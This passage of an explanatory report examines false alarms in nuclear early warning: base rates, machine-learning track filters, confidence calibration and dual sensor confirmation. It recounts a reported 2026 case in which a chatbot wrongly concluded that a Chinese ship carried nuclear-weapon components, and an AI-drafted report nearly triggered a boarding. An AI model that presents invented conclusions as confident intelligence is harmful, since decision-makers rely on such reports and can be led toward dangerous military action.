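The alert result is mostly arithmetic, since a country that cannot launch half the time should make about half as many mistaken launches. The submarine result depends more on the model's assumptions, particularly about how quickly officers resolve alarms. Both remedies could create dangers that the model leaves out. A country might launch a surprise attack from submarines that the other side believed were far away, or learn to detect when the other side's forces were off alert.

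### Why the estimates vary so much

The model multiplies several poorly known numbers, so their uncertainties combine. The probability that leaders would launch is especially uncertain. Barrett and colleagues had only one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket alert of 1995, which did not lead to a launch. They started by treating every launch probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and updating on this one case produced the one-in-three average. If leaders would almost never launch in peacetime, that figure is far too high.

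The false-alarm data covered only seven years and were about three decades old when the article appeared. Barrett and colleagues also assumed that Russia's system worked much like the American one. They found that uncertainty about decision times, the number of serious false alarms, and whether an apparent attack came from land or sea also strongly affected the result. They thought some inputs were probably too high, but warned that the total could be too low because the model left out some routes to war.

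The absence of nuclear war does little to narrow the range. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an accidental war would be grounds to reject an average risk above about 8 per cent a year, but not the lower risks they had estimated. If the true risk were 2 per cent a year, the chance of 37 years without a war would still be 47 per cent. Their median is close to the estimate of the engineer Martin Hellman, who put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1 per cent a year, but this is weak confirmation because they took their estimates of how often crises occur from him.

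The comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals. If the model overstates leaders' willingness to launch, for example, it overstates the risk both with and without a remedy, so its estimate of the proportional reduction may still be roughly right.

### Reasoning without a known base rate

Bayes' rule requires an attack rate, and arguably nobody has a defensible one. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war. An attack also depends on the decisions of an adversary who can adapt, so even a long peaceful record might be a poor guide to the next crisis.

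Researchers have tried other sources and got very different results. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent, according to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*. Spread over about twenty years, these figures come to roughly 1 in 400 and 1 in 2,000 a year. They cover wars between any countries, including wars that begin by mistake, so they are not estimates of the chance of a deliberate attack on one country.

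Standley and colleagues instead used wars between states since 1816 to estimate an 8.8 per cent yearly chance of an attack on NATO. Most of those wars were nothing like a nuclear missile attack. If each of these three figures replaces the attack rate in the illustration, the chance that an alarm is real ranges from 1 in 5,000 with the superforecasters' figure to 1 in 30 with the figure from historical wars.

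*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* describes such probabilities as potentially "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. A planner who is unsure of the attack rate can average the possible rates, but the average depends heavily on the highest one. If rates of one attack in ten thousand years and one in a hundred years seem equally likely, the average is about one in two hundred years.

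Another approach is to work out how often attacks would have to happen to justify a launch. With 2.5 false alarms a year, an alarm has an even chance of being real only if there are also about 2.5 attacks a year. For a leader who needs to be 95 per cent sure, there would have to be about 48 a year, or nearly one a week. No peacetime estimate is close to either rate, so a single alarm of this kind should not lead to a launch in peacetime, whether the true rate is one attack in a hundred years or one in ten thousand. The exception would be a leader who thought that waiting during a real attack was vastly worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake.

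Other conclusions do not depend on the base rate. Halving the number of false alarms doubles the odds that each remaining alarm is real, if the detection rate stays the same. Making forces more survivable raises the probability of attack needed to justify a launch. The National Academies likewise concluded that risk analysis can help compare policies even when the overall risk is highly uncertain.

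The base rate matters more in the debate over whether to keep missiles ready for prompt launch. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticises Nuño and Standley, along with the US Nuclear Posture Review, for not comparing the risk of a surprise attack with the risk of a mistaken launch. It argues that a surprise attack is unlikely because the United States has a large arsenal spread across land, sea and air. Comparing the two risks requires an estimate of how often each event would happen, and people can reasonably disagree about both estimates.

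The peacetime conclusion also applies only to the kind of alarm that a system is known to raise by mistake. Petrov's system reported five missiles. A report of hundreds of missiles from every satellite and radar would be much stronger evidence of an attack, because false alarms of that kind should be far rarer. How much rarer depends on whether one fault could produce the same false report in all the sensors.

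## What AI changes in detection and assessment

Infrared satellites constantly detect hot, moving objects, and software joins the detections into tracks, which are estimated paths of individual objects. Most tracks are not missiles. Sodders (2023) reported in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that US Space Force staff follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These false alarms are false tracks, which operators normally reject long before anyone calls a conference, so they are much less serious than a false attack warning.

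Sorting tracks suits machine learning, in which software derives its rules from labelled examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote. AI could also take on harder jobs later in the warning process, such as merging sensor data with intelligence or drafting assessments, but there is much less evidence that it can do these reliably.

### What is in use and what is planned

The best-documented project is a filter called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. It won an internal Space Force competition in 2022, and the defence company Northrop Grumman developed it for the Space-Based Infrared System. Sodders reports that, in a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, the filter could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* gives the reduction as 70 per cent.

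The Space Force expected to accept the filter for operations by March 2025, and *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* (Reim) also gave 2025 as the start of operational use. These accounts all describe a future delivery, so they are evidence of a tested prototype, not a fielded system. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still described what the software could do "if successful". The Space Force has accepted other new software for its missile-warning ground stations, which *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone* (U.S. Space Force) describes as more automated, but automation does not necessarily involve machine learning.

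A more ambitious project is at an earlier stage. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked companies to submit proposals by 24 September 2026. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for software that merges satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data would have to appear on the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. The software would produce alerts with confidence scores and could be used with an analyst checking each alert, a person supervising, or no person involved.

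DIU's project description does not mention nuclear warning, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as an aid to missile defence, where operators must quickly decide which targets to shoot at. But the same satellites and radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, and Agahi treats the project as a sign of where early warning is going.

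STRATCOM's plans are less specific. Hays quotes its commander, General Anthony Cotton, who told the Senate in March 2025 that the command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions, but needed more data scientists and better computing platforms to do so. His statement described plans and did not identify any AI system already used in nuclear warning.

Intelligence analysts already use AI. Before the chatbot boom, a Silicon Valley firm used it to study data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking and got results far beyond those of human analysts alone, according to Fortune (2024). Agahi writes that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets during the 2026 war with Iran. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every level of classification, according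 to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

### How a track filter works

In 1980, the American system already compared infrared signatures with those of earlier launches. A machine-learning filter extends this by weighing dozens of features at once, including motion, speed and altitude. Developers train it on past tracks that people have labelled real or false, and training adjusts each feature's weight until the filter's scores separate the two groups as well as possible.

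Several weak clues can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a certain brightness is three times as common among missiles as among false tracks, a certain acceleration four times, and a certain path five times. If the three clues are independent, a track with all of them is 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 times as common among missiles. But if bright objects also tend to accelerate for some harmless reason, the second clue adds little to the first, and multiplying the numbers exaggerates the evidence. A good filter learns such connections if its training examples contain them.

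An 80 per cent reduction would leave about 240 false tracks for each real event instead of 1,200. Operators would handle about 1,300 events a month instead of about 6,500, and each remaining track would be five times as likely to be real. The main benefit would be more time for each track. The effect on serious false alarms is harder to predict, because the filter removes the tracks that look least like missiles, and an alarm that reaches senior officers usually comes from something that looks very much like a missile.

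The developers describe the filter's role in two different ways. Sodders writes that it would reduce the false events presented to operators, which suggests that some tracks would never appear on their screens. But John Stengel, who ran the project's division at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET that the system would mark a doubtful track and still let the operator see it and decide. Hiding tracks saves operators more time than marking them, but it prevents them from overriding the filter when it wrongly rejects a real launch. Developers could compromise by moving rejected tracks to a separate list, which a second person samples for mistakes.

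### Faulty sensors and combined data

Agahi describes two further ways AI could reduce false alarms. The first is to spot patterns in the readings that suggest a broken sensor. Software can learn how a healthy sensor behaves, including its normal noise, and flag any departure. For example, if a group of detectors suddenly reported launches from places with no missile fields, the software could warn operators that the detectors might be faulty.

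A nuclear attack would also look unusual, so software that has only ever recorded peacetime readings might treat hundreds of simultaneous launches as a malfunction. An enemy might also begin an attack by blinding or destroying sensors. Operators should therefore check any sensor reported as faulty, and not take the report as proof that the warning is false.

AI can also combine more data. A satellite might detect a hot spot that could be a missile or a fire, and an image of the site might show which it is. People already make such comparisons, but software can make many more in a few seconds.

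Combining sensor data with intelligence reports, as DIU wants, risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the software raises its score for a possible launch because intelligence reports suggest that an adversary is preparing for war. An officer sees the high score, remembers the same reports and becomes even more confident. The sensor evidence has not changed, but the intelligence has influenced the judgment twice. DIU requires the software to record where its data came from. That record would help if the officer has time to check it.

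### Would AI have prevented the known false alarms?

The recorded incidents give a rough idea of what a better filter could achieve. The table's judgments are inferences from the causes of each alarm, because nobody has published a test of modern software on the original data.

| False alarm | Cause | Would a machine-learning filter have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Radar echoes from the Moon | Only if its examples had included Moon echoes, which the designers had not foreseen |
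| Mount Hebo, October 1979 | A falling rocket stage | Probably, by comparing the track with earlier re-entries and known orbits |
| NORAD, November 1979 | A simulated attack on live displays | No, because the false data entered after the sensors |
| NORAD, June 1980 | A faulty chip in a communications device | No, for the same reason |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Probably sunlight reflected from clouds | Perhaps, if its examples had included this rare alignment |
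| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A real rocket that resembled a Trident | Unlikely, because its flight was so similar |

The most useful remedies were often simple, such as the message checks that NORAD added in 1980. In 1995, receiving the launch notice would have helped the Russian radar crews more than a better classifier. In November 1979, software without machine learning could have compared NORAD's displays with the direct sensor data.

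A filter would have been most likely to catch the false alarms caused by natural effects and falling debris. But the Moon and the 1983 reflection were surprises, and a model that learns from past examples is least dependable when something happens for the first time. Once engineers understood each problem, they could fix it with ordinary changes to equipment or software.

### Too few real attacks to learn from

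Developers have recordings of missile tests, space launches and conventional missile attacks, but none of a nuclear missile attack, because no country has ever launched one. The existing recordings can be used to train a model to recognize a single missile, but they don't show what satellites and radars would register during a large nuclear attack, with hundreds of missiles in flight, jamming and perhaps nuclear explosions in space.

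Even for single missiles, the number of real examples limits what a test can prove. The Space Force has not said how many of the 100,000 tracks in its trial were real. If the mixture matched the ratio of 1,200 to 1, only about 83 were. A filter that discarded 3.5 per cent of real launches would have about a 5 per cent chance of keeping all 83, so the perfect result would not rule out that error rate. If half the tracks were real, the same result would rule out error rates above about 0.006 per cent.

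The ratio is uncertain. Applied to 6,500 events a month, it implies that only about five were real, which seems low for a period when Russia was firing ballistic missiles at Ukraine. The two figures may count different things.

How much a small error rate matters depends on whether the errors are independent. If a filter randomly missed 3.5 per cent of missiles, an attack with 200 missiles would still produce about 193 tracks, and nobody would overlook it. But a model that mishandles one type of missile may miss every missile of that type. A random miss would also matter more in an attack that began with a single missile, like the one Russian officers may have feared in 1995.

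Developers can fill some gaps with simulations, and DIU says that being able to generate or use synthetic data would strengthen a bid. Simulations let developers train a model on attacks that have never happened. However, the model also learns the simulator's mistakes, such as a wrong estimate of how brightly an enemy missile burns. Testing the model on simulations from the same source would not reveal these mistakes, because the test data would contain them too. DIU requires companies to document how they produced their data, so that government experts can examine the assumptions.

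Conditions also change after training. Stengel told C4ISRNET that developers would have to add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appeared, so the model may be weakest against the newest missiles. He also explained that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, presumably including faint objects that older satellites never registered. The filter's examples come from the Space-Based Infrared System archive, so developers would need to retest it before using it with the next generation of satellites. An adversary could also create unfamiliar inputs by spoofing the sensors or the classifier.

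### Confidence scores that do not match accuracy

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the software is right. Of the tracks that a calibrated model scores at 90 per cent, about nine in ten are real. A miscalibrated score can do more harm than no score, because it makes a guess look like a measurement. The 99.9 per cent certainty reported from Thule in 1960 was an extreme case of miscalibration.

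Modern machine learning does not remove this problem. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that newer image classifiers were more accurate than an older, simpler network but also more overconfident. A simple adjustment, fitted on extra labelled examples, largely corrected their confidence scores. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) found that calibration worsened as the data moved further from the training examples, and that an adjustment fitted on data resembling the training examples did not reliably fix it.

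The mix of real and false tracks in the training data can also distort the scores. To give a model enough missiles to learn from, developers might train it on equal numbers of each. A score of 90 per cent would then mean odds of 9 to 1 that a track in that mix is real. In operation, with 1,200 false tracks for each real one, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 1,200, or a chance of less than 1 per cent. Developers can correct the scores if they know the real ratio, but that ratio may change in a crisis.

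The Space Force can check the calibration of confidence scores for ordinary tracks, because thousands of events a month turn out to be real or false. It cannot check a statement such as "there is a 90 per cent chance that this is a nuclear attack" in the same way, because there have been no attacks to compare it with. DIU lists confidence scores and transparent reasoning as essential features, but lists a proven ability to validate the model against realistic test cases only as a feature that would strengthen a bid. A company could therefore meet the basic requirement for scores without showing that they are accurate.

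Shanahan warns that AI could create false confidence in the information that shapes leaders' view of a situation, including information from conventional sensors and intelligence systems outside nuclear command. One of these systems could give an assessment a badly calibrated confidence score, and the assessment could then reach a nuclear commander as an established fact, without the score.

### Language models and the Chinese ship

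A track filter gives a narrow answer that people can later mark right or wrong. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can mix correct facts, reasonable inferences and invented details in a single paragraph, all in the same confident tone. Such a model would be a strange choice for detecting missiles but an obvious one for summarising intelligence, and an error of this kind affected a military operation in the spring of 2026.

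CNN revealed the episode that September, citing four unnamed people. Schuler (2026) gives the fullest summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command was studying a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest (its cargo list) and asked about it. The system combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

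The analyst then used AI again, this time to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report within the military. Forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the boarding.

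The claim got past several people who might have stopped it:

1. **The analyst** could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest. It is not publicly known whether this happened. The mixture of sources would have made the answer harder to check, because the mistake could have come from the manifest, an intercepted message or an invented link between them.
2. **The readers of the report** saw a familiar format. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. Normally the format suggests that an analyst has weighed the evidence, but here AI had supplied the format as well as the conclusion.
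3. **The wider organisation** had no common rule that would have forced a check. CNN found that different parts of the military and intelligence agencies used different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.
4. **The planners** sent aircraft up before anyone had examined the underlying intelligence closely enough to find the error.

Going back to the evidence behind the report finally worked, but nobody has explained why officials did this when they did. If they routinely take a closer look before boarding a foreign ship, the system had one reliable check left, but if one person happened to be suspicious, the outcome depended much more on luck.

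CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official told the network that the two are not necessarily very different. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, which supplied the original information, responded to CNN's questions. CNN's report attributes the mistaken identification to the chatbot and credits officials with finding the error, but later summaries differ. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake to the analyst, and The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst with discovering that AI had produced the report.

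One of the sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The source may have been in a position to know whether the report was false, but the claim about war is a prediction. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but China might have responded with protests or sanctions instead of force. The account is plausible and detailed, but without documents or named witnesses it is less certain than the NORAD alarms, for which government records are public.

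Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision. An analyst asked the question, received the answer and sent the report. People can accept a machine's output too readily (automation bias), but the problem here was simpler. Readers who did not know that AI had written the report had no reason to read it with the extra skepticism that AI use called for.

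A false report about a ship's cargo could not set off an attack warning. But if a similar error led analysts to report that a country was dispersing its nuclear missiles, officers would be more willing to believe a false alarm that came soon afterwards.

### How often language models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they do not know a fact. Its AA-Omniscience test lets a model decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" counts only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

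| Model and developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not stated | 4% |

The rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions that a model either gets wrong or declines to answer, so a rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of all its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The one with a rate of 59 per cent would give about 18 wrong answers and decline the other 12, while the one with a rate of 4 per cent would give about one wrong answer and decline 29.

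The figures show that some of the most capable models still often guess, and that the choice of model can make a large difference. They do not give the error rate in military intelligence, because the test measures knowledge of facts, whereas the analyst in the ship case gave the chatbot documents to interpret. A model's score on the test might not predict how well it reads a document such as a cargo list. The ship incident also took place months before these tests, with a model that nobody has publicly identified.

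To learn more, the military would have to test its own tools on past intelligence questions with known answers, including some where the evidence was too weak to support any conclusion. It would also need to count missed threats, because a model that always declined to answer would have a hallucination rate of zero but be useless to an analyst.

### The case for AI as an aid to warning

Hays argues for using AI in nuclear command as part of a wider modernisation. The American system dates largely from the Cold War, and he lists several developments its designers did not plan for. China and Russia are deploying weapons that can attack satellites. Hypersonic glide vehicles can manoeuvre in flight, which makes their targets harder to predict. Nuclear-armed neighbours, such as India and Pakistan, have attacked each other with conventional weapons on a large scale. In his view, AI could give commanders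 a clearer picture of such events and support faster decisions. He also warns of automation risks and effects on escalation, and wants any use of AI to preserve meaningful human control.

Others put more weight on the dangers. Agahi cites a 2025 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) paper on military AI and nuclear escalation for the concern that AI-generated assessments could influence decisions without accounting for important information or uncertainties. She adds that software may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. Slovic and Lin worry about information overload in a crisis.

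These positions mostly concern different uses, so they conflict less than they seem to. A track filter would reduce the material that people have to examine, whereas Slovic and Lin fear an increase. Developers can also test such a filter against thousands of real outcomes. Language models make it easy to produce more reports, and the ship case suggests that the extra reports may look more reliable than they are. Judging an adversary's intentions is harder still, because there are few past cases to learn from and the adversary may be trying to mislead.

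The main disagreement is about speed. Supporters hope that faster processing will leave people more time to think, but in Blair's timetable only about three minutes pass between the satellite's detection and the warning teams' report. Even instant software could save no more than that, and it could not make the ground radars confirm the attack any sooner.

Three more minutes would still be valuable to a president who has about seven to deliberate. But if the warning comes three minutes earlier and the radar evidence arrives at the same time as before, the president spends more of the deliberation with only satellite data. The earlier warning helps only if the president uses the extra time to wait for the radar evidence.

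## How a second source confirms a warning

Dual phenomenology is the rule that two kinds of sensor, relying on different physics, should both detect an attack before officers treat the warning as confirmed. The American system uses infrared satellites and ground radars. The radars came first, and according to The Space Review, infrared satellites were attractive partly because they offered a check on the radars, which would reduce the danger of both surprise attacks and false alarms.

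The rule governs only how officers assess a warning, though writers sometimes describe it as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. A US president can legally order a launch based on the satellite report alone.

### Why the two sensors rarely make the same mistake

A natural event that looks like a missile to a satellite's heat sensor will rarely look like one to a radar at the same time and place, and the reverse is also true. Sunlight on high clouds probably caused the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983, but a radar would not have found anything moving along a missile's path. The Moon caused a false alarm at the Thule radars in 1960, but it has no exhaust plume for a satellite to detect. A satellite looking for hot exhaust would also have missed the rocket stage that set off the Mount Hebo alert in 1979, because the stage had burned out long before.

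A second sensor is a much weaker check when the object is a real rocket. A satellite and a radar could both have detected the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 correctly, and officers would still not have known what it was for. Dual phenomenology therefore protects mainly against detection errors. To correct a discrimination error, officers need more information about the flight, from a launch notice or a longer track.

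Both sensors might miss some weapons. Blair expects that stealthy cruise missiles fired from Russian submarines near the US coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

### The wait for the radar

In Blair's timetable for a Russian missile, the radars report 9 to 14 minutes after the satellite. But the warning teams have to report their confidence at four minutes. If they report high confidence then, only other satellites or strategic intelligence can support it.

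The wait for a second source depends on the missile's route. Blair told the NZ Herald that two radar sites in Alaska would detect a North Korean missile within a few minutes. By contrast, a Soviet weapon of the 1960s would have travelled in a low orbit and could have approached from any direction. The Space Review notes that radars might not have detected it until five minutes before impact.

An attack could also destroy the second source. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the whole system would work for only a short time. An enemy could also blind a radar without hitting it. Postol (2022) describes how X-rays from a nuclear explosion in space would ionise the air 60 to 80 kilometres up, making it absorb radar waves. When a radar detects nothing, there may be no missiles, the missiles may still be below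 its horizon, or the radar may be out of action. Officers have to know which is true before they count the lack of a detection as evidence against an attack.

### What a second sensor does to the odds

In the calm example used earlier, a single alarm had about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being real. The system raised 2.5 serious false alarms a year, and an attack occurred once in a thousand years. Now add a second sensor that detects 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in a thousand. Suppose its errors are independent, meaning that it is no more likely to be wrong when the first sensor is wrong. By Bayes' rule, its report multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990:

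odds after both reports = 0.0004 × 990 ≈ 0.39

Once a second sensor confirms the alarm, the probability that it is real is about 28 per cent. That is about 700 times higher than before, but the alarm is still probably false. Such a system would confirm a false alarm about once in 400 years, which is more often than real attacks are assumed to occur.

A common-cause failure is one fault that corrupts several supposedly independent sources at once. If one false alarm in a hundred comes from such a fault, perhaps in a computer that handles both sensors' data, the chance that the second sensor confirms a false alarm is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. Confirmation then multiplies the odds of an attack by only 90, which reduces the probability of an attack after both warnings to about 3 per cent. The system would confirm a false alarm about once every 36 years.

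The table extends the example to a third sensor as good as the second, and to a crisis in which the expected attack rate is one a year.

| Sensors reporting an attack | Chance it is real, calm period | Chance it is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.04% | 28% |
| Two, independent | 28% | 99.7% |
| Two, with a shared fault behind 1 false alarm in 100 | 3% | 97% |
| Three, independent | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
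| Three, with a shared fault behind 1 false alarm in 100 | 4% | 97% |

When sensors share a fault, improving them or adding more hardly helps. Even if the second sensor had no errors of its own, the calm figure would stay below 4 per cent. Reducing the shared fault to one false alarm in a thousand would raise it to about 16 per cent. Engineers would therefore gain more from giving the two sensors separate computers, software and data links than from buying a third sensor that feeds the same computer.

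In June 1980, the false missile counts at several command posts all came through one faulty device, so they were effectively one source. The sensor data that showed the counts were false came by a separate route.

The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and nobody could measure the real figure directly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a shared fault causes fewer than one in a hundred serious false alarms, analysts would need about 300 such alarms, none of them caused by a shared fault. At 2.5 serious false alarms a year, that would take 120 years. Analysts can study minor alarms or deliberately introduce faults in a test facility, but they would find only the kinds of fault they thought to test.

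If two sensors each detect 99 per cent of attacks, requiring both to report an attack raises the share missed from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. The wait for the second report is a bigger drawback, but in a crisis it provides a lot of information. If the sensors are independent, a 28 per cent chance of attack rises to 99.7 per cent when the radar confirms the alarm. It falls to about 0.4 per cent if the radar is working, has had time to detect the missiles and reports nothing.

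### STRATCOM's rules for checking a report

The most detailed public rules are in SI 534-16, the censored 2011 STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analysed. The censored parts include the ten measures STRATCOM uses to judge regional warning. Hayes thinks one of them is the time needed to obtain dual phenomenology, but the released text does not confirm this.

STRATCOM rates how well its infrared and radar systems cover the areas from which an attack might come. A system earns the top rating, green, if it covers at least 75 per cent of its assigned area. If both systems covered exactly 75 per cent of the same area and their gaps did not overlap, only half of it would be covered by both. So even when both systems are rated green, a second sensor may not be able to check every launch.

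**Stereo coverage** means that two satellites watch the same area from different angles. For regional warning, STRATCOM gives an area a green rating only if it has complete stereo coverage. Two lines of sight fix a missile's position in three dimensions. They also help operators recognize reflected sunlight like that of 1983, because the second satellite should not receive the same flash.

*SBIRS* (2008), an Arms Control Wonk article by the physicist Geoffrey Forden, describes an image that an American warning satellite took of a rocket launch in November 2006. Low clouds near the edge of the Earth appeared very bright because the Sun, Earth and satellite almost lined up. Forden thinks the satellite's rapid scanning helps distinguish missiles from natural events, which are less likely to imitate a missile at many successive points, but he advises against relying on it. Stereo coverage uses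 two satellites to view the same event, but it does not provide dual phenomenology, which requires sensors that detect different physical effects. Both satellites measure infrared light, and the same ground station may process their data, so a software fault there could affect both.

**Two-action release**, the peacetime rule for regional warning units, can be met by one operator pressing the release button twice. This prevents accidental releases, but an operator who wrongly believes an attack is under way will press twice, much as the warning officer in Hawaii clicked "yes" to confirm the false alert in 2018. Relaxing the rule in a crisis saves perhaps a second or two and removes the protection when a mistaken report would be most dangerous.

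A unit that learns it has released a false report must immediately send a cancellation message and open a telephone conference to repeat the correction by voice. If a fault keeps producing false reports, the unit can shut down its own transmissions. These procedures are clearer than those Hawaii's agency had, but a correction may not reach everyone. STRATCOM tells staff to expect no answer from some conference participants, particularly during real events, because they may be busy with more urgent tasks.

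STRATCOM also has to prevent one report from looking like two. Warning centres receive the same message over a fast link and a slower one built to survive an attack, and software deletes the second copy. A unit may also report one missile under two track numbers, and must then cancel one. If either safeguard failed, an officer might mistake a duplicate for a confirmation.

Regional and national warning share satellites and a mission control station in Colorado, so a regional report and a national one may repeat the same error. Regional theatres use **assured warning**, a standard that is faster but more prone to error. Hayes worries that the central system could quickly spread and amplify a regional mistake. The danger is greatest during a regional war, when armies may fire hundreds of missiles a day, compared with the six to 20 that the Colorado base handles on a quiet shift.

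The instruction also covers satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions. These give much stronger confirmation than a second view of a missile, but only after a weapon has gone off.

### When a crisis counts as the second source

During the Cold War, strategic intelligence could take the place of a second sensor. Under the two-of-three rule that Blair described, NORAD gave intelligence the same weight as satellites or radars, and any two of the three were enough for high confidence. NORAD was also ready to count the unexplained loss of a sensor in a crisis as a sign of attack, so a crisis and a broken satellite could have produced high confidence even though no sensor had detected a missile.

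The equal weighting does not account for the second sensor's ability to reject false alarms, which intelligence about a crisis lacks. In the worked example, either one raises the chance of a real attack to about 28 per cent, because the crisis multiplies the attack rate by a thousand and the second sensor multiplies the odds by 990. But a radar examines the particular objects that the satellite has reported, and would reject 999 false alarms in a thousand. Intelligence about a crisis stays positive for as long as the crisis lasts, so it supports every false alarm that occurs in that time. At 2.5 serious false alarms a year, a 30-day crisis has almost a one-in-five chance of containing at least one.

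The evidence for the rule is Blair's research on NORAD's practice, and other accounts do not match it exactly. Barrett and colleagues, who quote his account, also describe a stricter peacetime procedure, in which NORAD reported high confidence only if more than one separate radar confirmed the launch. Under the two-of-three rule, a satellite and one radar would have been enough. The passages Hayes quotes from the 2011 instruction contain no two-of-three rule. They direct warning staff to give NORAD's commander "all source information", which presumably includes intelligence, but do not explain how much weight it should carry.

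### Four false signals in one night

Unrelated reports can also seem to confirm one another because they arrive together. On the night of 5 November 1956, British and French forces were attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal, the Soviet Union was facing an uprising in Hungary, and Moscow had just sent London and Paris a strong warning. *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, by the political scientist Paul Bracken, describes four alarming reports that American commanders then received.

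| Report | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey | Radar had picked up a flock of swans |
| A hundred Soviet fighters over Syria | A much smaller escort was bringing Syria's president home from Moscow |
| A British bomber shot down over Syria | The aircraft had come down with a mechanical fault |
| A Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea | The ships were on a long-planned exercise |

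General Andrew Goodpaster, a White House aide, reportedly feared that the events might trigger NATO's war plan, which then called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The reports came from different sources, including radar, a listening post and intercepted communications, so they might have passed a simple test of independence. But each described a different event, and none confirmed that another was a sign of attack. Bracken argues that people treated the timing of the events as evidence that they were connected.

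Coincidences of this kind become more common as a warning system monitors more things. Suppose it monitors 100 unrelated kinds of alarming event, each with a 1 per cent chance of occurring on a given night. The chance that four particular events occur on the same night is one in a hundred million, but four or more of the 100 will occur together about one night in fifty. An officer who considers only how unlikely tonight's particular combination is will greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

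In a crisis, the events may be related. When two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the US coast in April 1978, the United States put several bomber bases on higher alert and dispersed aircraft, which the Soviet Union apparently detected. The submarines soon withdrew. Bracken fears that in a more serious crisis each side would take the other's precautions as evidence of an attack. A false alarm could then produce its own apparent confirmation. One country would react by preparing its forces, the other would respond, and the first country's intelligence would report the response.

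Bracken accepts that duplicate checks make it very unlikely that a single fault would start a war in peacetime. The 1956 case supports his point about how people interpret simultaneous reports, but it did not lead to an attack, and he admits that the White House's reaction is not fully known.

### How AI could remove the independence

AI-written intelligence could make a confirmation circular. Suppose a satellite raises a false alarm and bases increase their readiness in response. A language model's summary of incoming reports then lists this activity as a sign that war is more likely. An officer who reads the summary as strategic intelligence now has two positive sources under the old NORAD rule, although both began with the satellite. The false 2026 report about a Chinese ship shows that readers may not know when AI has written such a document. There is no public evidence that any country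 has used AI-written intelligence to confirm a nuclear warning, so this danger is an inference from known weaknesses.

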